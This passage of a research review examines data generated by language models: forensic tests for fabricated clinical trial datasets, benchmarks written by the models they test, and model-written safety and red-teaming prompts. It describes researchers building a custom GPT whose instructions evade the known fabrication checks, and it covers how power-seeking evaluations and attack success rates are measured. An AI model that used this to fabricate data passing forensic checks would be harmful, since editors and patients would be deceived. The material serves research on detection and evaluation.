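A mismatch often has an innocent cause. The age may have been recorded at enrolment rather than at surgery, one patient may be missing from the average, or somebody may have computed an index before rounding the height. The fertility researchers contacted the original authors about any discrepancies. *Potential COVID-19 test fraud detection* describes similar caution with final digits. The paper classed the 10% of test centres with the largest chi-square values as conspicuous, which would select one centre in ten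 even if all were honest. Health authorities then investigated the selected centres they did not already suspect, considering explanations such as opening hours and staff numbers.

### A second round of fabrication

Interviewed by Hanson in December 2023 for *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, Taloni and Wilkinson disagreed about how much these tests would help in future. Taloni said that he and his colleagues had used a simple prompt, and that a determined fabricator could fix each flaw with further prompts. Wilkinson had collected other GPT datasets and found them all "pretty poor". He argued that most fabricators have little skill and would not know what to ask for.

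Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, tested this in November 2024. Wjst, who had criticised the first dataset, was now one of the authors. They asked GPT-4o for 12 datasets from three fictional eye trials and ran 304 tests on them. The tests found 103 marks of fabrication (33.9%), most of them of these kinds:

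| Mark of fabrication | Number found |
|---|---|
| Names that did not fit the recorded sex | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Very weak correlations between variables (below 0.1) | 12 |
| Wrongly calculated ages | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in final digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shapes | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

The seven digit patterns can affect at most seven of the 12 datasets, so an auditor who relied on final digits alone would have missed at least five.

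Taloni and colleagues then built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions, and wrote those instructions to take account of the marks found in the first round. Its 12 datasets showed only 14 marks in 304 tests (4.6%). The paper reports a reduction of 29.3% (95% confidence interval 23.5% to 35.1%), but these figures are percentage points. The number of marks fell by 86%.

Four of the new datasets passed the whole examination as authentic, while the others still had suspicious distribution shapes or other problems. The four may have passed by chance, because 14 marks scattered at random over 12 datasets would leave three or four without any. Even so, a fabricator needs only one dataset that passes and can discard the rest.

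It is also unclear how far 4.6% is from the rate for genuine trials. If every test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, 304 tests on genuine data would produce about 15 marks. Some tests, such as the comparison of names with sex, probably have a much lower rate. Applying the same examination to genuine datasets would provide the real-versus-real baseline.

The result supports Taloni's prediction but does not fully answer Wilkinson's objection, because the people who built the custom GPT knew the forensic tests well. However, someone with that knowledge could write the instructions once and share them with people who lack it.

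### What a passed test is worth

The marks from the first round had become target statistics in the second, so a pass became weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how many fabricators know the test. Suppose a quarter of submitted trials are fabricated. Genuine trials pass a weekend check 95% of the time, fabricators who don't know about it pass 5% of the time, and those who do know pass as often as genuine trials:

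| Fabricators who know the check | Chance of fabrication if a trial passes | Chance of fabrication if a trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 86% |
| Half | 15% | 77% |
| All | 25% | 25% |

When half of the fabricators know the check, a pass is much weaker evidence that the data are real, but a failure is still strong evidence of fabrication. The same asymmetry applied to the critics in SynSmith. When all of the fabricators know the check, neither result helps distinguish real data from fabricated data. The old tests are therefore still worth running to catch careless fabricators, but passing them is not enough reason for an editor to accept a trial as genuine.

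*Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on genomics, describes an arms race that forensic experts are likely to lose. This is a prediction, but GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer models are much better at writing and testing code. A model that can run the digit test itself can correct its digits without an expert's help.

A fabricator can make a dataset pass every published test, but investigators with real data for comparison can still check relations that nobody has listed, such as how three measurements vary together. Evidence outside the dataset is harder to generate. Wjst points out that the fictional transplant trial would have no entry in a study registry and no backup of its data. The fertility researchers asked for proof of ethics approval when a trial had neither registered in advance nor reported such approval. The Integrity Tool developed by Hunter and colleagues also covers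 more than the data. According to *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, 13 of the tool's 31 items concern the study as a whole and 18 concern the individual records.

### Synthetic patients without deception

Barr, Guo and Sezgin (2025), in *Zero-Shot Generation of Synthetic Neurosurgical Data with Large Language Models*, wanted to create shareable substitutes for the records of 139 neurosurgery patients aged 65 or over in Milan. The full prompt, which they published, gave GPT-4o means, standard deviations, ranges, category shares and one correlation, of 0.57, between complications after surgery and a decline in the patient's ability to function.

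GPT-4o generated ten datasets of 139 patients and one of 1,390. For comparison, Barr and colleagues trained CTGAN, a neural network that generates tabular data, on the real records. The first three rows of the table use scales on which 1 means identical.

| | GPT-4o, 139 patients (average of ten) | CTGAN, 139 patients | GPT-4o, 1,390 patients | CTGAN, 1,390 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of means | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.981 |
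| Similarity of numerical distributions | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.889 | 0.934 |
| Similarity of category shares | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.965 | 0.911 |
| Correlation (0.57 in the real data) | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The means were nearly perfect, as expected, because the prompt supplied them. The numerical distributions were less accurate. Their score is 1 minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the real and synthetic cumulative distributions, so the large GPT-4o dataset had an average gap of 0.111. Two random samples of 139 and 1,390 real patients would have an average gap of roughly 0.08 by chance. CTGAN's average gap was slightly smaller than that, at 0.066, presumably because it had trained on the same 139 patients.

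The prompt also specified the correlation and said that "Every condition must be met exactly". In the ten small datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, whereas real samples of that size would mostly fall between about 0.45 and 0.67. In the large dataset, where chance matters much less, it was still too weak. Putting a statistic in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a match, especially when the statistic depends on two columns at once.

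GPT-4o had to invent a height and weight for each patient that agreed with the body mass index, and to convert logarithms back into ages and lengths of stay. It did every calculation correctly in all 11 datasets, so recomputing the values would not have exposed these patients as synthetic. The files also had no names or dates to check.

Barr and colleagues also trained classifiers on the two large datasets to predict which real patients would decline. The F1 score, which combines the share of declining patients found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.706 for GPT-4o's data and 0.705 for CTGAN's. Both scores are somewhat inflated because Barr and colleagues chose each classifier's cut-off by its performance on the same real patients.

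The published rates imply that the classifier trained on GPT-4o's data flagged 62 patients, 36 of them correctly. In the real data, 63 patients had at least one complication. The classifier may therefore have learned little more than the one relation in the prompt, that patients with complications tend to decline. Comparing it with a rule that flags every patient with a complication would show whether the other columns added anything.

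Barr and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few relations between variables. They also suggest that future users could generate several datasets and keep the best one, which would hide how much the results vary. Two of their ten datasets had a correlation of 0.58, almost exactly the requested value.

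## Benchmarks written by the kind of model they test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which developers use to compare language models. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Some developers now have language models write the questions, and unlike people who fabricate clinical trials, they say so. They often defend such a benchmark by showing that models score about as well on it as on one that people wrote, but similar scores don't establish that the two tests measure the same thing.

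### Why developers use generated tests

Developers use models to write benchmarks partly to save money, as with other synthetic data. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025) had a model write new versions of two reading tests and found this orders of magnitude cheaper than paying people. Developers also use models to widen coverage. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) at Deutsche Bank seek tests for regulated fields, where privacy rules restrict the use of real data, and for languages with few tests of their own. Developers use generated safety questions and synthetic agent traces for similar reasons.

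Generated questions can also be new, whereas public benchmarks leak into training data, which inflates the scores of models that have seen the answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*SILENCER*, 2025) found that some models did worse, relative to other models, on generated tests than on established human-written ones. They traced this to leaks that had inflated those models' scores on the human-written tests.

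Generated questions sometimes repeat existing ones, though. Gill and colleagues compared 50 generated questions from one of their tests with the existing questions about the same passages and found that nine were paraphrases.

In *AutoBench* (2025), models set tasks for one another and several models judge the answers. The resulting rankings agreed well with those from three established benchmarks, and agreement was better with several judges than with one.

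### Two reading tests, written again

Gill and colleagues recreated two tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement in a passage, for example whether an animal with premolars could be an adult manatee, given that adult manatees lack them. DROP questions require counting, arithmetic or comparison. Both tests also include edited versions of passages or questions, to check whether a model still answers correctly when a detail changes.

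GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the new questions. Gill and colleagues first gave it the instructions that the human writers had received, but only three of the first 16 CondaQA questions were valid. They then split the task into smaller steps, generated more questions than they needed and used automatic checks to discard the bad ones. One of these checks tested whether a question was valid. To be valid, a CondaQA question had to be about an implication of the negated statement, and a DROP question had to require reasoning with quantities and have an answer that the passage didn't state.

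The researchers revised the prompts several times, tested each version on 16 questions and kept the best. The best CondaQA prompt produced 81% valid questions in its small sample but 73% in a final sample of 114. For DROP, the figure fell from 100% to 89%. Picking the top scorer from small samples favors prompts that did well by luck, and the larger final samples corrected for this.

Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare generated questions with human-written ones. The researchers accepted 65% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. Each test had only about 30 pairs, so the gap is about two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP. Judged by the written guidelines, then, the generated questions were about as good as the human-written ones.

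To score the models, Gill and colleagues took the valid questions, collected three people's answers to each, and kept those on which at least two people agreed, which left about 60 generated questions per test. The CondaQA columns give accuracy, and the DROP columns give an F1 score for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
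|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Average | 74.1 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 81.6 |

Every model did better on the generated questions. The DROP gap is probably misleading, however, because the human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. Gill and colleagues disclose this but could not fully explain it. They needed human-written questions that came with human edits, which limited their choice of sample. The smaller gap on CondaQA is better evidence, because the two models they checked on a larger CondaQA set scored about the same as on the small one.

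### What a validity check leaves out

One DROP passage describes an American football game. The human-written question about it, "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?", requires finding both touchdowns in a long account and subtracting. GPT-4-Turbo generated a question about how many touchdowns one player had scored, and the answer is two. Both questions are valid because both require reasoning with quantities.

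A validity check marks each question as valid or invalid, so a test of any difficulty can pass it completely. Suppose models answer 95% of easy questions correctly and 55% of hard ones. They would average 75% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 91% on a test with nine easy questions for every hard one. If all the questions are valid, both tests have a validity rate of 100%.

Checking can even make a test easier, through the filter effect that Cheng and colleagues measured in their clinical notes. If people agree on the answers to 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, keeping only those questions turns an even mix into one that is 58% easy. Gill and colleagues suspect that their prompts had a similar effect. Splitting the task into small steps made the questions valid but may also have made them easier.

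They also think that human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. Reviewers who judge only whether a question follows the guidelines may prefer the plainer one, even if the unusual human question tests a model better.

### Separating strength from an advantage on one's own test

A model may find its own questions easier than other models do. The scores alone don't reveal this, because they also depend on how strong the model is and how hard the test is. In this invented example, three models each write a test and take all three:

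| | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71 | 75 | 80 | 75.3 |
| Model B | 60 | 76 | 75 | 70.3 |
| Model C | 52 | 62 | 73 | 62.3 |
| Average | 61 | 71 | 76 | 69.3 |

Model A has its lowest score on its own test, which seems to rule out an advantage. But A's test is hard for everyone. To remove the effects of strength and difficulty, subtract the model's average and the test's average from each score, then add back the overall average. For model A on its own test, this gives

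71 − 75.3 − 61 + 69.3 = 4.

The result is 4 for every model on its own test and −2 on the other two. The difference of 6 points is the advantage built into the example. The 4 alone understates this advantage because the inflated scores also raise the averages. Without the advantage, model A would beat model B by 5 points on all three tests, but B's extra 6 points put it first on its own test.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) applies the same subtraction to 11 models that judged conversations about images. The weakest model in the study gave itself the largest advantage, 12.9 points. The method assumes that model strength, test difficulty and this advantage simply add up. With only three models, it can recover the average advantage but blurs the differences between models. It also can't show that all the generated tests are too easy, which requires a human-written test for comparison.

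### Two measures of self-bias

Yuan and colleagues measure a model's self-bias by comparing its results on a test it wrote with its results on a human-written one. They divide the model's score on each test by the average score of a group of reference models on that test, then subtract the ratio for the human-written test from the ratio for the model's own test. If a model scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one, and the reference models average 60% on both, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.

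Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests and compared them with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points. A leaked human-written test would make a model's self-bias look smaller, since it raises the ratio they subtract.

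*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks to measure self-preference and needs no human-written test. The measure is a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other models' benchmarks, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, for translation into English. All three translated every text, and the model that wrote each text also scored its translations.

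| | Average rank from its own benchmark | Average rank from the other two | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | −0.55 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark, including Claude, which the other two ranked last on average. But these figures can exaggerate the effect. If three equally good models each put themselves first and the others in random order, each would get rank 1 from itself and an average of 2.5 from the others, a self-bias of −1.5. A fair judge would give each an average rank of 2, so each model would have promoted itself by only one place. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison models may have biases of their own.

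They also replaced the judges with MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations. The bias from the texts alone was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. For GPT-4.1, the texts could therefore account for most of the self-bias, while Claude's came mainly from its judging.

### Wrong answers in the key

The largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found was errors in the answer key. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key will often make the same mistake when it takes the test. Suppose 12 of the 100 answers in its key are wrong, and it repeats eight of those mistakes. It gets eight points it should not have, and a model that answers all 12 correctly loses 12 points.

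To separate the sources of bias, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time. In mathematics, using the model's own answer key for human-written questions produced a bias of 0.092. Having the model rephrase human questions produced 0.021, and using its choice of questions produced 0.025. The last experiment called for people to rephrase and answer the generated questions, but the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini instead, so its errors may have affected the result. The three figures add up to 0.138, more than the total bias of 0.103, which means the sources overlap. The published figure of 67% for wrong answers is a share of the 0.138.

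GPT-4-Turbo showed no clear advantage on the questions it wrote for Gill and colleagues. On CondaQA it gained 3 points, less than the average of 7. This may be because people had supplied the correct answers, which would have removed the largest source of any advantage. *SOMA* (2026), a video benchmark, takes a similar precaution. Gemini 2.5 Flash both writes its questions and takes the test, but it only fills in fixed templates, and the correct answers come from existing annotations of the videos.

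Translation has no single right answer, and Xu and colleagues found other reasons why a model scores better on a benchmark it wrote. A model that writes a text together with its translation tends to produce text that it can translate well. Even when the two weren't written together, each model's texts in less common languages were repetitive in a distinctive way. Severe repetition affected 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

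Xu and colleagues argue that self-bias is small in languages the models write well. The results for translation out of English support this, but those for open-ended chat are mixed. GPT-4.1's self-bias in chat was −0.21 in English and −0.22 in Bemba.

### How far the corrections work

To repair each test, Yuan and colleagues had the models share ideas for topics, rephrase one another's questions and help correct one another's answer keys. They then pooled the questions from several models, and finally took more questions from the tests whose scores agreed best with the pool's. The correlations in the table are between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on the human-written ones.

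| | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, common sense | Correlation, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.110 | 0.65 |
| After three repairs | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.093 | 0.66 |
| Pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Pooled with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.81 |

Pooling questions from several models accounted for most of the reduction in bias, largely by diluting each model's advantage. If five models each write a fifth of a test, each has an advantage on only a fifth of the questions. The repairs contributed less, and the accuracy of the answer keys, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

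The common-sense results are the better evidence for the weighting. Yuan and colleagues used the human-written mathematics and language tests to choose their rule over two others, so those tests were no longer fully held out. A correlation of 0.81 is a clear improvement, but models of similar strength could still switch ranks.

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the bias by keeping the 50 most varied texts out of each 200. Compared with keeping a random 50, this reduced the bias from the texts by about a fifth for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and removed it for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, this selection made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

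### An average difference of 5.7%

STELLAR-E, the system that Sordo and colleagues built, generates topics, questions and reference answers. A second model scores the output from 1 to 10 and sends back or discards anything below 8. Optional steps remove near-duplicates and rewrite the questions to make them harder. Sordo and colleagues compared 1,500 generated questions in each of two languages with as many from Mintaka, a human-written set of general questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of two other models:

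| | Mintaka | Generated | Difference, as a share of ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 8.17 | 8.74 | +5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Italian | 8.00 | 8.58 | +5.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, English | 5.69 | 6.78 | +10.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Italian | 4.28 | 4.35 | +0.7% |

Sordo and colleagues cite the average of the four differences, 5.7%, as a sign of comparable quality (the rounded figures give 5.8%). One of the overall scores appears to be wrong. The overall score should be the mean of the scores for accuracy, relevance and completeness, as it is in every other row. For Gemini on the English Mintaka questions, the mean is 8.56, but the reported overall score is 8.17. With 8.56, the first difference would be 1.8% and the average 4.8%.

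The closest match in the table occurs because errors in opposite directions offset each other. On the generated Italian questions, Llama's score was 0.35 points lower for accuracy, 0.37 higher for relevance and 0.21 higher for completeness. Sordo and colleagues note that the generated questions may not reproduce the reasons for a model's low score.

The pipeline also rewrote questions to make them harder, which pushed the scores down. Gemini's English difference was 12.6% at first, 9.7% after the removal of near-duplicates and 5.7% after the rewriting. Making questions harder is a sensible aim, but it lowers the average score whether or not the questions become more like Mintaka's. The gap in ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording a model's answer shares, widened after the rewriting. ROUGE-L was 0.40 on Mintaka, while on the generated questions it fell from 0.32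 to 0.09.

Sordo and colleagues report that real questions remain slightly harder than generated ones, especially for smaller models. Llama fits this pattern in English, but in Italian Gemini's scores rose more on the generated questions. For Gemini, machine translations of the English Mintaka questions gave scores closer to those on the real Italian questions than the generated questions did. For Llama, the two were about equally close.

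### Average scores, rankings and single questions

Similar average scores on two tests suggest only that the tests are about equally hard for the models tested. If two models score 80% and 60% on one test and 60% and 80% on the other, the averages are identical but the ranking is reversed. Sordo and colleagues tested only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 2, and almost any test would put Gemini ahead, so their results provide very little evidence about rankings.

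The results from Gill and colleagues show that a larger rise in scores does not always mean a larger change in ranking. On DROP, the average score rose by 21 points, but the five models stayed in the same order. On CondaQA, it rose by only 7 points, but GPT-4o moved from last place to first. The rank correlation was −0.3, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Gill and colleagues conclude that a generated test cannot reliably replace a human-written one, even for comparing models.

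That may be right, but their CondaQA ranking is too unstable to prove it. With about 60 questions, each is worth nearly 2 percentage points. When Gill and colleagues repeated the test with a separate chat for each passage, Qwen got about four more of the same generated questions right and rose from last to first.

Rankings are more robust when the models differ clearly in strength. Xu and colleagues studied benchmarks written by three frontier models. Each model's benchmarks favoured it against the other two, but all the benchmarks ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

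Small samples can also make two tests look equally hard. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares 13 models on 27 natural and 282 synthetic cases of conflicting information. On average, the models recognised the conflict in 36.0% of the natural cases and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. The paper treats the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.12) as showing that the synthetic cases successfully replicate the difficulty of the natural ones. But that p-value is compatible with the synthetic cases being anywhere from about 9 points harder to 1 point easier. Answers to the synthetic cases also scored 14 points lower on faithfulness to the source documents.

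Two benchmarks can produce the same average scores and model rankings but differ on individual questions. Suppose models average 50% on two tests. On the first, half of the models solve each question. On the second, every model solves the same half of the questions, so they all get the same score and the test cannot be used to distinguish them. *Benchmark^2* (2026) therefore checks how well a benchmark separates models, and looks for questions that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong.

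An easier test can still separate stronger from weaker test-takers. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), a field study with students, found that generated questions were easier than standardised ones, but 36% of them were highly effective at separating students by ability, compared with 21% of the standardised questions. The generated questions worked best for students slightly below average. Similarly, an easy generated benchmark could help compare weak models but not the best ones.

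Asking a model for harder questions is an unreliable remedy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) finds that models had trouble recognising hard questions in a reading and writing test, and that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The generation method also affects difficulty. In *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026), people found questions from a system of several cooperating models harder than those from GPT-5 alone.

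Having models attempt the questions measures difficulty more reliably. *Ask-E* (2026) gives a question writer credit when exactly one of two solvers answers correctly. Selecting questions this way would make the gap between those two solvers a target statistic, so a held-out test would need different solvers.

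## Safety tests and red-teaming prompts written by models

Exam-style benchmarks come with answer keys, so people can check whether a model's answer is right. Many safety tests instead measure how often a model does what its developers want to prevent, and this rate depends heavily on which prompts the test contains.

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses before someone exploits them. With a language model, red teamers usually write prompts to draw out harmful responses. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that a person or another model judges successful. Model-written evaluations are test questions generated by a language model, often to find out how another model tends to behave. By one estimate from 2024, 45% of the benchmarks in SafetyPrompts, a database of AI safety tests, include such questions.

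### Questions about a model's inclinations

Perez, Ringer and colleagues made the method well known in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). One of their collections covers 16 traits that might make advanced AI risky, such as a desire for power or a willingness to cooperate with copies of itself. Each multiple-choice question has one answer that shows the trait. The model being tested replies with a single letter, and its score is the share of replies that show the trait. The collection has about 24,500 questions, and people wrote roughly a third of them.

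For the rest, one model wrote candidate questions and another judged which answer showed the trait. Perez and colleagues kept the questions the judging model labelled most confidently, and crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with most of the labels. But this filter favours obvious questions, much as checking the answers can favour easy questions in a benchmark. People also find obvious questions easier to label, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the questions measure the trait well.

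### An audit of both halves

In 2024, a group of researchers audited this collection. Since people and models had written questions about the same traits, the two halves should have drawn similar answers. The auditors gave both to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the average difference was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The largest gap was in Haiku's answers about power:

| Questions about seeking power | Written by people | Written by a model |
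|---|---|---|
| Haiku's answers that counted as power-seeking | 25% | 88% |

A developer would have concluded that Haiku rarely seeks power if they used the human-written questions, and the opposite if they used the model-written ones.

However, the auditors also found that the answer keys for two traits, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, were inverted. They don't say whether this affected both halves, or whether they corrected it before computing the rates. If only one half had an inverted key and it was left uncorrected, the true gap would be 13 points instead of 63, whichever half it was. Inverted keys can't explain every large gap, because the gap also exceeded 40 points for a model's willingness to cooperate with other versions of itself, and the auditors report no inverted key there.

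They then converted each question into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and reduced each list to two numbers for plotting. On the power-seeking questions, a simple classifier separated the human-written questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Differences in topic, formality and format may all have contributed. The human-written questions always ended with the word "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did, so a program that checked only the last word could separate them perfectly. The human-written questions also had up to eight answer choices, while the model-written ones had two.

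Other faults were more serious. Some model-written answer choices contained hints, such as a note that the answer was correct or a remark about whether it showed a desire for power. A model could score well by following these hints, whatever its inclinations. Other answer choices contained stray code. Some entries had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times.

The human-written half was also an unreliable standard. GPT-4o mini, which the auditors used as a judge, gave it an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written half. Even the examples researchers had written to guide the generator averaged only 7.5. The judge was also a language model, so it may have scored the model-written questions higher partly because of their style.

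The auditors had newer models write replacement questions, which reduced the difference in answers to two or three points and the classifier's accuracy to 70%. They got these results only after adding topics extracted from the human-written questions to the prompt, so the close match partly reflects those topics. They left these topics out of their final dataset to avoid copying the gaps in the human-written half. They also discarded questions that scored below 7, which raised the average score to 8.5. The cut-off would have raised the average even if the judge's scores were poor measures of quality.

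A more direct check was to ask a model to answer each question in the most power-seeking way it could, and then in the least. If the answer stays the same, the question can't measure the trait. If 40% of the questions in a test always get the harmless answer, a model that gives the power-seeking answer to all the others would score only 60%.

### How practitioners make and judge the prompts

Red-teaming prompts are meant to make a model do something harmful, whereas the audited questions ask what it would do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work with such prompts. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about how large AI companies work.

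Twenty of the participants saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They cared about both the success rate and how much of that space they had covered. Many relied on existing datasets, and so inherited the original makers' decisions about which harms to include. One participant focused on illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities.

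Reused prompts can also be less varied than they look. One participant found that most of the harmful actions listed in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, were rewordings of one another. Such repetition makes success rates less precise. If 500 prompts contain only 50 distinct requests, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, a 20% success rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 500 independent prompts.

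Deciding whether a prompt had succeeded was also hard. Some responses began with a refusal and then complied, while others contained instructions too inaccurate to be dangerous. Participants mostly used classifiers or language models as judges because they had too many responses to read, but one noted that a model judge could give the same prompt different scores. Eight participants used some human evaluation. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

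Participants also reported that a prompt could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This matters for datasets built by the common method of keeping only prompts that have already succeeded. One participant, for example, searched real conversations for adversarial prompts and kept only those that had drawn a response a safety classifier labeled harmful.

### Why the success rate falls on a second attempt

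Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate prompts are weak and succeed 2% of the time, while the other 100 are strong and succeed half the time. Trying each prompt once gives about 18 successes from the weak prompts and 50 from the strong ones, a success rate of 6.8%. If a researcher keeps only those 68 prompts, every prompt in the dataset has succeeded, and the recorded success rate is 100%. When the researcher tries them again on the same model, the expected rate is

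(18 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.5) / 68 ≈ 37%.

The model did not become safer between the two attempts. The prompts that succeeded on the first attempt were lucky, including the strong ones, since only half of the strong prompts succeeded that time.

The general formula follows from the acceptance formula. Let *p* be a prompt's chance of success, and let E stand for the average over all candidates. A prompt enters the dataset with probability *p*, so its weight among the selected prompts is *p* / E[*p*]. Averaging *p* with these weights gives the expected success rate on a retest:

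E[*p* × *p*] / E[*p*] = E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

In the example, E[*p*²] is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.02536, and dividing by 0.068 gives 0.373. Because E[*p*²] equals the square of the average plus the variance, one can also write the retest rate as

E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*].

Selection therefore finds better prompts if the candidates differ in strength. In the example, it raises the true success rate from 6.8% to 37%. If all candidates were equally strong, the retest rate would fall to the original average. It would stay at 100% only if every candidate either always worked or never did.

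The number of attempts also matters:

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept out of 1,000 | Recorded success | Success on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on a single attempt | 68 | 100% | 37% |
| Succeeds on both of two attempts | 25 | 100% | 49% |
| Succeeds at least once in ten attempts | 265 | 100% | 20% |

Keeping every prompt that succeeds in any of ten attempts produces a larger dataset, but most of its prompts are weak ones that succeeded by chance. A reader who sees only the successful prompts can't tell how many attempts the researcher allowed.

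A judge's mistakes have the same effect. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful, all the weak prompts' successes could be false alarms. Repeating the attempts would expose most of them, unless the judge makes the same mistake every time. A model that always gives the same response to the same prompt would also reproduce all its results in a retest, although its next version might not.

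Selection can also make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose another model is equally vulnerable overall, but to an unrelated set of prompts. On the 68 selected prompts, it would fail 6.8% of the time, while the model used for selection would fail 37% of the time even on a fresh attempt. The dataset puts the model that helped make it at a disadvantage, which is the reverse of self-bias.

### The same success rate from different harms

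Researchers who know that selection inflates the rate might adjust their dataset until it has the same success rate as one that people wrote. Suppose 20% of the prompts in a human-written set succeed, and the set covers dangerous medical advice and leaks of private data. A generator has produced prompts about insults, which succeed 60% of the time, and about software piracy, which succeed 10% of the time. If *x* is the share of insult prompts, the researchers need

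0.6*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.2,

which gives *x* = 0.2. A set with one insult prompt for every four piracy prompts has exactly the right success rate, but it doesn't contain a single prompt about medicine or privacy. Its distribution over kinds of harm has a total variation distance of 1 from that of the human-written set.

Comparing the rates for each kind of harm would reveal this immediately. Testing a different model might reveal it too, because that model would probably have different weaknesses.

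### NodeSyn and the search for realistic risks

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to control which harms a synthetic test covers and to base those harms on documented cases. Their system divides a topic such as medical advice into three levels of increasingly specific subtopics. Experts review the top two levels, and a model trained on 2,576 expert examples generates the third. Reviewers judged 88% of this model's output accurate, up from 60% before training. Another model searches the web for sources about each subtopic and notes which countries and social groups they mention. The system then combines the subtopics and this information into test queries.

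Rashid and colleagues judged the queries mainly by how often they made four unnamed models fail. In the medical test, a failure meant answering without any warning or any mention of being an AI. Queries from a model without the taxonomy produced an average failure rate of only 6.5%. The human-written and NodeSyn queries were much harder:

| Medical failure rate | Human-written | NodeSyn, two levels | NodeSyn, three levels |
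|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20.3% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Model B | 31.8% | 26.1% | 32.3% |
| Model C | 17.5% | 26.7% | 31.3% |
| Model D | 24.9% | 23.0% | 28.8% |
| Average | 23.6% | 24.9% | 29.8% |

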